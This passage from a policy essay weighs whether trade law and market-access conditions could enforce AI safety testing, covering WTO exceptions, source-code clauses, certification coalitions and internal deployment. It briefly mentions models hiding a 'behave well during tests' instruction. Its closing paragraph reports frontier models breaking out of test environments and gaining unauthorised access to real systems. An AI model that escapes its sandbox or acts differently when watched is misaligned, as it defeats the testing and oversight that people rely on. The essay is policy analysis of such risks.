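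The standard is therefore easy to meet once there is an emergency, but an emergency is harder to show. The United States relied on the same exception when it made exporters in Hong Kong label their goods as Chinese, and when it put tariffs on steel and aluminium. It lost both cases in 2022. The panel in the tariff case held that worldwide overproduction of metal was not grave enough to count as an emergency, according to Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*.

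This exception requires a crisis between states, so if A and B have ordinary relations, B could not use it simply because frontier models are dangerous. An attack by one of A's models on B's power grid might create such a crisis, but B wants to test models before anything like that happens. If A and B were close to war, B could bar A's models whether or not they had passed a test. The security exception is therefore more useful for excluding a rival's AI than for enforcing a common safety rule.

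The same article lets A withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A could use this to avoid explaining in a dispute what its model can do to computer networks. B would then have to find out through its own testers or keep the model out.

### How the design of the rule changes the result

If B has promised market access and national treatment for remote sales of this service, the details of its testing rule matter more than the rule's purpose.

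| B's rule | A's best complaint | B's best defence | Probable winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier models take the same test, and B accepts equivalent foreign results | The ban is a quota of zero | The rule concerns quality, or is necessary to protect life | B |
| Only B's own laboratory may do the test | The rule is more burdensome than necessary | Foreign laboratories are less reliable | Depends on B's evidence |
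| B's own developers are exempt | National treatment | General exceptions | A |
| B accepts C's certificates and refuses to consider A's | Most-favoured-nation treatment and recognition | Security, if there is an emergency | A, in normal times |
| B bars all models from A, even tested ones | Most-favoured-nation treatment and market access | Security, if there is an emergency | A, in normal times |

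If B had made no promises in the sector, A would lose most of its complaints about testing, but it could still object to the last two rules in the table. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies either way.

### A safety clause like the one for banks

Governments already have a stronger defence when they regulate finance. Under the "prudential carve-out" in the WTO's Annex on Financial Services, nothing in GATS prevents a country from taking measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or keeping the financial system stable. If a measure conflicts with the rest of GATS, the country may not use it to avoid its commitments, but the carve-out does not require the measure to be necessary.

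In Argentina–Financial Services, Panama challenged Argentina's stricter rules for service suppliers from countries that did not share tax information with it. Argentina used the carve-out to defend its rules on reinsurance and on access to its capital market. Panama argued that the carve-out covers only domestic regulation, since that is its heading. The Appellate Body disagreed and held that it can cover any kind of measure affecting financial services.

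The panel that first heard the case had interpreted "prudential reasons" to let a government act against a danger that is not imminent, provided the measure has a rational cause-and-effect relationship to the danger. Argentina's two rules failed this test, but Argentina did not lose the case. The Appellate Body reversed the findings of discrimination because it found that the panel had not properly established that the suppliers were alike.

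An equivalent clause for AI might allow countries to test, monitor or stop AI systems to prevent serious harm, as long as they did not use such measures to avoid their commitments. This would help B most where Article XIV is weakest, because B could act against a danger that had not yet appeared and would not have to prove that no milder rule would work. It might also ease Mattoo's worry that strict trade rules discourage governments from opening a service at all.

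A government could use the clause to protect its own AI industry in the name of safety. Bank regulators have decades of shared practice, including international standards on how much capital a bank should hold, which helps judges recognise measures that have nothing to do with prudence. AI regulators have much less shared practice. The clause could reduce this risk by requiring countries to publish their tests, apply them to local developers and consider results from equivalent foreign tests. These conditions would restore some of the scrutiny the clause was meant to remove, but an honest regulator could meet them.

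Changing GATS would require very broad agreement, so countries could start by putting the clause in smaller trade agreements. GATS also lets them add commitments on standards and licensing to their own schedules, so a group could promise to use common AI tests without waiting for everyone else.

A carve-out would still only permit B to protect its market, without requiring A to test anything. B could more easily threaten the company with the loss of its customers, but the loss would be no larger.

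### Newer rules on data

Since GATS came into force, countries have signed many smaller trade agreements with rules for the digital economy. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, studied 16 agreements between 50 countries that contain rules relevant to AI. They scored the wording of each rule from 1, for recognising an issue, to 5, for a binding obligation.

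| Subject | Agreements with a rule | Average strength of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data across borders | 16 | 3.9 |
| Data privacy | 12 | 4.3 |
| Location of computers | 7 | 5.0 |
| Open government data | 4 | 5.0 |
| Domestic data infrastructure | 1 | 2.0 |

Khorana and Mahate also scored how prominently each agreement presents its rules. On average, the agreements reached only 40% of the maximum score. A few countries write the texts that others copy, and Japan, Canada and Britain rank highest. About three-quarters of the world's countries have signed no such agreement, and new adoption slowed sharply after 2022.

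The scores are approximate because Khorana and Mahate weight a rule's place in the text as heavily as its legal force, and because they code one promise that a country "shall endeavour" to keep as a full obligation but score similar promises elsewhere lower. The counts are more informative. None of the five subjects is the safety of AI models, and the rules that appear most often in binding form mainly protect companies from governments that would restrict their data. Trade agreements have therefore done more to spread the conditions for selling AI than to make it governable.

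These rules could affect the example if B wanted the company to keep a copy of its model, or records of its use, on computers in B. Governments call such a requirement data localisation. An inspector can seize a computer in B without asking A for help. But seven of the agreements restrict requirements of this kind, and B's freedom would depend on which one it had signed:

- The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact that includes Japan, Canada and Australia, prohibits such requirements but makes an exception for legitimate public policy. B would have to show that it went no further than necessary.
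- The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has no exception of its own in this clause, so B would have to use general exceptions like those in GATS.
- The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which includes China, Japan and the countries of Southeast Asia, has a similar prohibition. A footnote lets each country decide for itself whether its policy makes a restriction necessary.

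B could avoid most of this trouble by testing the model remotely. That would show what the model does, although B would have to trust that the company ran the same model for customers as for testers.

Members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, have generally preferred softer wording. Khorana and Mahate found that ASEAN's earlier e-commerce agreement only encourages members to reduce barriers. In October 2025 ASEAN's ministers announced that they had substantially concluded talks on a broader Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they planned to sign in 2026. Its subjects include data flows, digital payments, cybersecurity and cooperation on AI. Looser obligations would give a member such as Singapore more freedom to test foreign models, but less protection if a neighbour used a test to keep out Singaporean firms.

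### May a tester read the code?

Source code, the text in which programmers write software, may matter most for testing, but Khorana and Mahate did not include it among their five subjects. Several recent agreements prohibit governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, because companies fear that officials will pass it to local competitors. The USMCA clause also protects algorithms expressed in source code, while the CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software.

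Critics say these clauses could block audits of AI. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that such a clause could prevent the EU from requiring outside checks of AI systems. An auditor who sees only a system's answers may miss a fault that appears in rare conditions, or a hidden instruction to behave well during tests.

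The agreements contain answers to this criticism. Under USMCA, a regulator or court can obtain source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it protects the code from disclosure. B could argue that testing a particular model before release is a specific examination. A would reply that a demand made of every developer is a general condition of sale, which the agreement forbids. It is also unclear whether independent testers count as regulators. Some later agreements reduce this doubt by mentioning the bodies that certify products.

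A frontier model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which no programmer writes. Weights do not look like source code, and it is debatable whether they are an algorithm, which USMCA defines as a defined sequence of steps. If they are neither, B might be free to demand them. But weights are much more valuable than most of the code around them, so a company would have good reason to refuse to hand them over, even if the treaty allowed the demand. Testers could instead inspect the weights on the company's own computers.

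The best solution is to write an exception into the text. It could allow access for safety tests before release, including by approved independent testers, and make those testers liable for leaks. The prohibition would still serve its original purpose, because governments could not use the exception to help local competitors.

The American government has itself become less committed to these clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for proposals on data flows, localisation and source code in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. About 80 members finished an agreement in July 2024. It covers matters including electronic signatures and online consumer protection, but has no general rules on data flows or source code. The United States still did not endorse it. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires every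 member's consent, and India was among those that objected.

### Who would decide the case?

A panel could still hear A's complaint against B. But if B lost, it could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. The United States did this after losing the steel case.

Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. They include the EU, China, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States or India. The case could therefore end in a binding decision if A were China and B were Australia, but either side could leave it unfinished if A were the United States.

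Winning a case may not achieve much either. After US–Gambling, the United States kept its betting laws and began to withdraw its promise on gambling. GATS permits this if a country gives notice and negotiates compensation for the members affected, so B could also withdraw a promise that conflicted with its AI tests. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in obligations to the United States, mostly by ignoring American copyrights and patents. This was a large sum for Antigua but far too small to change American policy.

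A weak court makes it easier for B to keep untested models out, because A cannot force B to admit them. But it also leaves B more exposed if A is powerful and punishes it without going to the WTO. In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. If he imposed such a tariff because of B's testing rule, B could win its case before a panel and still face the tariff years later.

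## Could access to markets be used to enforce common AI rules?

A country that acts alone in barring untested models may suffer more than the developer does, especially if the developer's government retaliates. If many countries set the same condition, the developer stands to lose more sales, and its government has more countries to confront. Governments already apply similar shared conditions to banks, airlines and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

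### Certifying countries

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call it jurisdictional certification, because an international body would certify each country's regulation of AI and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work in four steps:

1. The new body, the International AI Organization, agrees minimum standards with national regulators. A country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and any data centre with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
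2. The organisation checks whether a country has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
3. Members admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain has a certificate.
4. Members refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to countries without one.

The third step could apply even to products that contain no AI. If a carmaker designed a car using a model trained in an uncertified country, members would have to refuse the car. This would be very hard to police, because a finished design may not show which model was used. Trager and colleagues mention timber as a possible guide, because auditors trace certified wood from the forest to the shop. The rule would be much easier to apply to AI services, where the customer at least knows who the supplier is.

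Punishing a violator is costly, so each member would prefer that the others do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions on violators a condition of certification. A government that wanted to keep trading with a violator would then have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. They concede that this stricter version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a few large markets left.

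National regulators would inspect the companies because states with leading developers would not want foreigners in their laboratories. But other members would then have to rely on the American regulator's account of American companies. Trager and colleagues also admit that some standards are hard to write without knowing trade secrets. A limit on computing power, for example, becomes too loose if a company secretly learns to train the same model with a tenth of the computation.

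In a Foreign Affairs article of 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed a version that governments could set up within months. Leaders would found the body with a summit declaration, so no parliament would have to ratify a treaty. Its standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would not have to send anyone to California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, because laws are public, but reading the law would not show whether anyone enforces it.

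Companies that rent out computing power would look for violations on their own machines and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the article. Providers in all member countries would have the same duty, so none would risk losing customers to a laxer competitor in another member state. But the largest providers are American, so this part of the plan would achieve little without the US government's consent.

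### Certifying companies, or relying on their regulators

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want "middle powers" such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU to act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Their October article for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), proposes that these countries make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on a programme before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

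LaForge and Orr's plan differs from jurisdictional certification mainly in that the company has to qualify, whatever its government does. Suppose an American developer passes every test but American law does not require any. Members would have to exclude the developer under jurisdictional certification but could let it in under LaForge and Orr's plan, so a company excluded under their plan could not blame its own government.

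A third approach is Mattoo's bargain, in which the exporting country protects foreign customers in return for an open market. He and Joshua Meltzer of the Brookings Institution applied it to data in *International Data Flows and Privacy* (2018). Under Privacy Shield, for example, companies publicly promised to follow certain privacy principles, and America's Federal Trade Commission could pursue any that broke the promise for deceiving consumers. Mattoo and Meltzer see this as a way for countries to trade without adopting the same privacy law.

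| | Jurisdictional certification | LaForge and Orr | Mattoo and Meltzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to qualify | The exporting country | The company | The company, under its home regulator's supervision |
| What the exporting government must do | Regulate to the common standard | Nothing | Protect foreign customers |
| What happens if it refuses | All its developers lose access | Companies can still qualify | There is no bargain |
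| Who can inspect the laboratory | The home regulator | Auditors, if the company agrees | The home regulator |

Mattoo and Meltzer's bargain leaves the importer the least to enforce, because an official with legal power over the company enforces the rules, but it also depends most on the exporting government's goodwill. As long as Washington refuses foreign influence over its AI rules, LaForge and Orr's plan is the most practical of the three. A coalition could start with that plan and switch to certifying countries later.

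### Lists of risky countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, is Trager's main precedent. The G7 group of rich countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Experts from other countries assess a government's laws and how well they work, but the FATF has no inspectors in banks. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list".

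Members must make extra checks on business with blacklisted countries. A bank that fails to do so properly risks fines of billions of dollars and may lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop dealing with those countries. Grey-listing does not oblige other countries to do anything, but it can be expensive for the listed country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

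The pressure has changed many laws. Trager notes that FATF membership has grown from 16 to 40, and that about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. By its own count, the FATF found in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many of them were still poor at using those rules to catch criminals. An AI body that relied on reading statutes could expect a similar gap between law and enforcement.

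The lists have had less effect on powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies. Congress eventually passed a law on the subject, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States has never been on either list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not list the country, although Ukraine had asked it to.

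AI also differs from finance in who could enforce the rules. Banks fear the FATF largely because they need dollars, and American regulators control access to the dollar system. The most powerful country in finance therefore enforces the rules against everyone else. In AI, the most powerful country is the one whose companies most need supervision, and a coalition of importers has nothing as indispensable as the dollar to withhold.

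### Audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot close any country's airspace, but the United States, China and the EU close their own, using the agency's standards as a minimum.

American regulators downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 because of problems in the Mexican regulator's procedures. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, even if their own safety records were good. American airlines remained free to expand. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. A careful AI company in an uncertified country would be in a similar position.

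One government's decision can also prompt others to make their own, without first negotiating a joint response. Trager and colleagues give the example of Britain, which stopped all flights to Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt in 2015 after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed.

This method probably works best in aviation. Airlines want to avoid crashes, crashes are public, and a plane has to land somewhere the importing country controls. Regulators also had decades of accident investigations to learn from when they wrote the standards. AI regulators have had few serious accidents to study, so a rule that looks sensible now may test the wrong thing.

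### Closing trade to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up the chemicals, so each had a reason to leave that to others. The treaty therefore banned trade with non-members in the chemicals, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member that obeyed the treaty's rules could ask members to treat it as one of them.

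As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. The trade ban thus helped turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' compliance costs, and those countries had ten extra years to meet the rules. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

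It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade ban, because chemical companies had found affordable substitutes and the United States expected to gain from the treaty even if it bore much of the cost. A tested AI model is a good substitute for an equally capable untested one, but not for a more capable one that competitors can buy six months earlier.

The treaty's members also considered refusing goods that had been made with the chemicals but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them during manufacturing. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A ban on goods designed with the help of uncertified AI would face the same difficulty, so a coalition would do better to restrict AI services, not goods such as cars.

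The economist William Nordhaus modelled a similar arrangement for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and asked which would want to stay in. With no tariff, the club collapsed. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not bring in every region.

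The reason is that the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff harms an outsider equally at any carbon price. For AI, this suggests that conditions on market access could enforce incident reports and routine tests more easily than a long pause in development. Nordhaus also found that taxing only the carbon in imports gave outsiders too little reason to join, so his tariff covers all imports. A coalition that restricts only AI products may have the same problem. But a tariff on all American or Chinese goods would break coalition members' WTO commitments and invite retaliation on the same scale.

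In each of these precedents, the members also controlled most of the relevant market or had the support of the United States. Trager and colleagues cite research which suggests that treaties linked to trade achieve their aims more often than other treaties. But much of that evidence comes from treaties about trade and finance, which countries may obey because they profit from them, so it is weaker evidence that trade penalties would make governments obey a treaty on something else.

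### When would a company comply?

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, after running costs, of which 30 comes from the coalition. If it refuses the coalition's tests it loses the 30, so it complies if the tests cost less than that. The two simplest complications are delay and punishment. Let c be the direct cost of the tests, d the share of its earnings elsewhere that it loses because the tests delay its model, and p any penalty from its home government. The company complies if

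c + 70d + p < 30.

If the tests cost 10 and there is no penalty, it will comply as long as delay costs it less than 29% of its earnings outside the coalition. Other circumstances change either the cost of complying or the loss from refusing:

| Situation, with tests that cost 10 | Cost of complying | Loss from refusing | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay and no penalty | 10 | 30 | Yes |
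| Delay loses it 10% of earnings elsewhere | 17 | 30 | Yes |
| Delay loses it 30% of earnings elsewhere | 31 | 30 | No |
| 10% delay, and its home government imposes a penalty of 15 | 32 | 30 | No |
| 10% delay, and it can earn 20 by selling the freed computing power elsewhere | 17 | 10 | No |
| 10% delay, and the coalition also withholds inputs worth 20 to it | 17 | 50 | Yes |
| Its home government requires the same tests anyway | 0 | 30 | Yes |

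The delay matters only if the company holds the model back everywhere. It could instead release the model immediately in other countries and launch in the coalition after the tests. That would cost the company less, but the tests would not protect anyone from a model that was dangerous from the first day. A coalition that wanted testing before any release would have to require it explicitly and accept a higher cost of complying.

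How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on its competitors. If all the leading developers want the coalition's 30, they will all wait for the tests, and none will lose much ground to the others. Chinese developers might gain, but perhaps by less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind American developers, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held their models back for six months, their Chinese rivals would wait longer for new models to learn from, though the American companies would still lose some revenue.

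Competition can also increase the pressure, because a company that takes the tests can pick up customers from a rival that refuses. A developer that expects to win 15 of new business this way would lose 45 by refusing, instead of 30.

The penalty in the fourth row has a precedent. From 2012 the EU tried to make foreign airlines pay for their carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that allowed the government to forbid American airlines to take part. The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights in November 2012. Although it had one of the world's largest aviation markets, it could not override a direct order from the airlines' own governments.

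The company might also offer the coalition last year's model, which has already passed the tests. If the company kept 20 of the 30 this way, it would lose only 10 by refusing to test the new model. The coalition could end up with safe but older AI while the untested model went on sale everywhere else.

A coalition can lose its influence suddenly. In the second row, complying costs the company 17. If members that account for 14 of its earnings leave, the remaining market is worth only 16, so the company refuses to comply. The remaining members then have neither access to the model nor influence over it, so they will be tempted to leave too.

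### What Anthropic sells abroad

The 30 in the example may be more than a coalition of importers could reach. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential copy of the company's securities filing, reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If the American share was 65%, a coalition would have needed to account for six-sevenths of Anthropic's foreign sales to make up 30% of its revenue.

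Anthropic has many more users abroad than these figures suggest. It said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But consumers bring in little of its revenue. About $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage and only $789 million from subscriptions, so a country can have millions of users and still have little influence over the company.

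Revenue also overstates what the company would lose, because serving those customers uses expensive computing power. Anthropic listed a shortage of computing power among its main risks in its public filing, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). A company short of computing power might be able to use the coalition's share for other customers, as in the fifth row of the table. The coalition's influence would grow if computing power became plentiful and customers scarce.

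Two other facts in the filings favour the coalition. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. Investors who value the company at around $2 trillion are paying for future sales, many of which would have to be abroad. A threat to close a third of the world market might worry them more than this year's accounts suggest.

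Anthropic also sold 47% of its services in 2025 through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Both companies have data centres, staff and many other customers in the countries that LaForge and Orr have in mind. If a coalition made platforms responsible for the models they offer, Amazon might remove an untested model from its European catalogue even if Anthropic were willing to defy the rule. The FATF works through banks in a similar way.

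### Suppliers can close the market first

Exporting governments can also cut off trade in AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

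Ramzanali and Lenhart say that Washington lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars who regard this kind of presidential regulation as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A foreign customer could not have looked up what a developer had to do before its model could be available again. Under a certification scheme, the conditions would be public and apply to every country.

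China has a similar power. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for TikTok's users, to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which companies need a licence to export. If Beijing restricted frontier models in the same way, it might be able to control what its companies install abroad. But it would find it harder than Washington to cut customers off, because anyone can already download many Chinese models.

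Importing states may not be able to use market access as leverage over AI models that they aren't being offered. ORF Middle East notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking and at defending against it. It suggests that most states may have to build their defences on open models for now. A coalition that locked out American developers would make its members more dependent on open models, which are the hardest for any government to control.

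The threat also has to be worth carrying out. Suppose people in the coalition pay 30 for a model that is worth 50 to them, a gain of 20. If the next best model would give them a gain of 15, they lose only 5 by shutting out the first. If no other model comes close, they lose nearly the whole 20, and the developer has reason to think the coalition is bluffing. Brookings advises middle powers to aim for a modest goal of enough capacity, choice and ability to switch suppliers to preserve some bargaining power. A government's threat is much more believable if, for example, its hospitals can move to another model within a week.

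Some importers supply inputs that AI developers cannot easily replace. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany makes the optics for them, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials. Trager suggests that these suppliers could refuse to sell to countries that fail the standards. In the table, withholding inputs raised the loss for refusing the standards from 30 to 50, and the real effect on a developer could be far greater.

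It would also be slow and dangerous. A ban on chip-making machines would take months or years to affect the supply of chips, and data centres would keep using the chips they had. American controls on chips for China are a partial precedent. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion article, says they have been fairly successful at keeping the best chips out of the country, yet Chinese developers stayed within months of the lead. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine them cutting off American companies over a safety test.

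Middle powers might use the same advantage to obtain access to AI. Forethought describes a deal in which they keep supplying the United States with chips and keep getting its best AI in return. Safety tests could be part of such a deal. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should help these countries pursue their national interests instead of global governance. A coalition may well last longer if it gives its members dependable access to AI than if it only asks them for sacrifices.

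### Retaliation and hidden protectionism

The United States would probably threaten tariffs against a coalition that kept American models out, as it has over digital taxes. The members could promise to respond together, and a 2023 law already allows the EU to retaliate when another country uses trade to coerce it. But AI is a small part of most countries' trade with the United States. A member that sells many cars there could lose more from a car tariff than it would gain from the coalition's tests, and would be the first to leave.

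The coalition could make retaliation less likely by asking for what American companies have already promised. In their accord with the Trump administration, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If the coalition accepted the reports of competent American auditors, the tests would add little cost, and Washington would have a weaker case that foreigners were attacking its industry. The coalition would gain mainly by making a voluntary promise a condition of sale, but it would give up some independence by relying on auditors whom the companies pay.

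A safety rule can also protect local firms. France, for example, might be tempted to favour tests that Mistral passes easily. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, suspects a related motive among the leading companies, since they benefit from rules that raise barriers before latecomers catch up. OpenAI could easily afford a $10 million test that could put a start-up out of business.

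Both problems have partial remedies. The coalition could test only models above a certain capability level, publish the tests, and apply them to its own developers, which would also help it in a dispute at the WTO. Trager and colleagues point to the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. The bodies that certify products under its schemes review one another's work, and countries may not make a manufacturer repeat a test it has already passed. Protectionism would be harder to hide if Brazilian and Japanese testers had to agree that a French test was fair.

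### Poor countries and absent powers

A poor country with no frontier developer may still need a certificate to buy chips or sell software. Trager and colleagues propose that the international body monitor companies for any government that asks, so that small states need not set up an expensive agency. The home state would still have to enforce the results. In aviation, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped the Kyrgyz Republic after a 2016 audit found serious problems.

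Cheap certification would not remove every burden. For example, if Kenya had a certificate and China did not, a Kenyan company that built a farming app on a free Chinese model could not sell it to members, because the whole supply chain has to qualify. The company would have to rebuild the app on a more expensive model, so Kenya would bear part of the cost of protecting rich countries. An exemption for low-risk products would solve most of this problem, and a fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for the rest.

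Poor countries could also join a rival system. Ramos (2026), in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, counts 38 countries in China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If the organization issued its own certificates, governments could choose the easier set of rules, and buyers would learn little from either certificate.

The most serious weakness is that the United States and China might both stay out. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that neither would accept a freeze unless it could confirm that the other was honouring it. Conditions on market access avoid part of this problem, because a company can take a safety test without knowing what its foreign rivals are doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes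 could work without trust between the two governments.

Trager would try to bring in the United States and China by giving each a permanent place in a core group that decides by consensus, though both would still have to follow the rules. If consensus means that every member must agree, either government could block the withdrawal of its own certificate. The FATF, which also works by consensus, has had much more success with Mauritius and Pakistan than with the United States. Barring countries from voting on their own cases would help, but Washington and Beijing might then refuse to join.

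According to Actualno, he thinks the scheme is worth starting without the United States and China, because it would reduce the danger from other countries and because American and Chinese companies would have to follow its rules to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. The first claim is sound, but for now most of the danger comes from the United States and China. The second depends on the arithmetic above. Based on Anthropic's figures for 2025, a coalition of nearly all those customers would have had roughly the 30 it needed to enforce a moderately expensive rule.

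A coalition that began this way should therefore ask for little at first. Requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours would place almost no burden on them and delay no model, and Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach four weeks sooner. Requiring months of testing before any release would be worth more, but a company could reasonably decide to give up the market instead. Trager accepts that his scheme could not match the inspections used in nuclear arms control, or stop secret government projects without tracking chips and visiting sites.

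## Which parts of advanced AI would trade rules not reach?

Conditions on market access affect a developer only when it wants to sell to foreign customers. A developer can train a frontier model, test it, use it for its own research or supply it to its own country's army without offering it abroad.

Importing countries can extend the condition to the company as well as the model it sells, for example by requiring independent oversight of every powerful model the company runs. This works only if the company has sales to lose and somebody can check what it does.

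### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called Model 2. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

AI companies may keep more of their best models internal in future. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article from November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic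 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are.

If companies kept such models to themselves, a rule requiring tests before sale would miss the most dangerous models, which would be too dangerous to sell. The companies could still profit from them. Some people told Mills that companies could keep the models internal and sell products based on them, in fields such as science and mathematics. A country that imports a drug can test it, but the test will reveal very little about the model that designed the drug.

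Internal use can also be riskier than sale. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often run internal versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Companies also use these models to build the next ones, so an internal mistake may affect the products they sell later.

The developer's own government can write rules for internal models, order the company to stop using them and take it to court. What it mainly lacks is knowledge. Customers, researchers and competitors soon find faults in a product on sale, but news of an internal model normally comes from the company. Kwon and Casper compare several attempts to fix this:

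- **California** requires large developers to send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. The state has no independent way to check them, and a company may change a model daily.
- **New York** has a similar duty and also makes large developers register every two years. The register identifies the companies but not their internal models.
- **A federal bill** would let officials demand code, training data and weights. They would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on models that break its rules applies only once a model leaves the developer's hands.

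A foreign government usually lacks all four abilities. The EU may be an exception, although its AI Act is largely a law about market access. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that this could include an internal model that staff use in a European office. If only staff in California used the model, the EU would have a weaker claim, though the Act also covers some systems whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo considers the question open. Kwon and Casper say that even if the Act applies, a company owes regulators a detailed report only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mostly see the company's general safety policy and reports of serious incidents.

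An importing country could avoid this uncertainty by making oversight of internal models an explicit condition of sale. The American shrimp rule that WTO judges accepted similarly covered how foreigners fished as well as what they sold. But a developer would probably resist audits of its most secret work much more than tests of a finished product, so the coalition would need to account for a larger share of the developer's sales to make it agree.

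### Training and testing

Models can do harm before a company decides whether to sell them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

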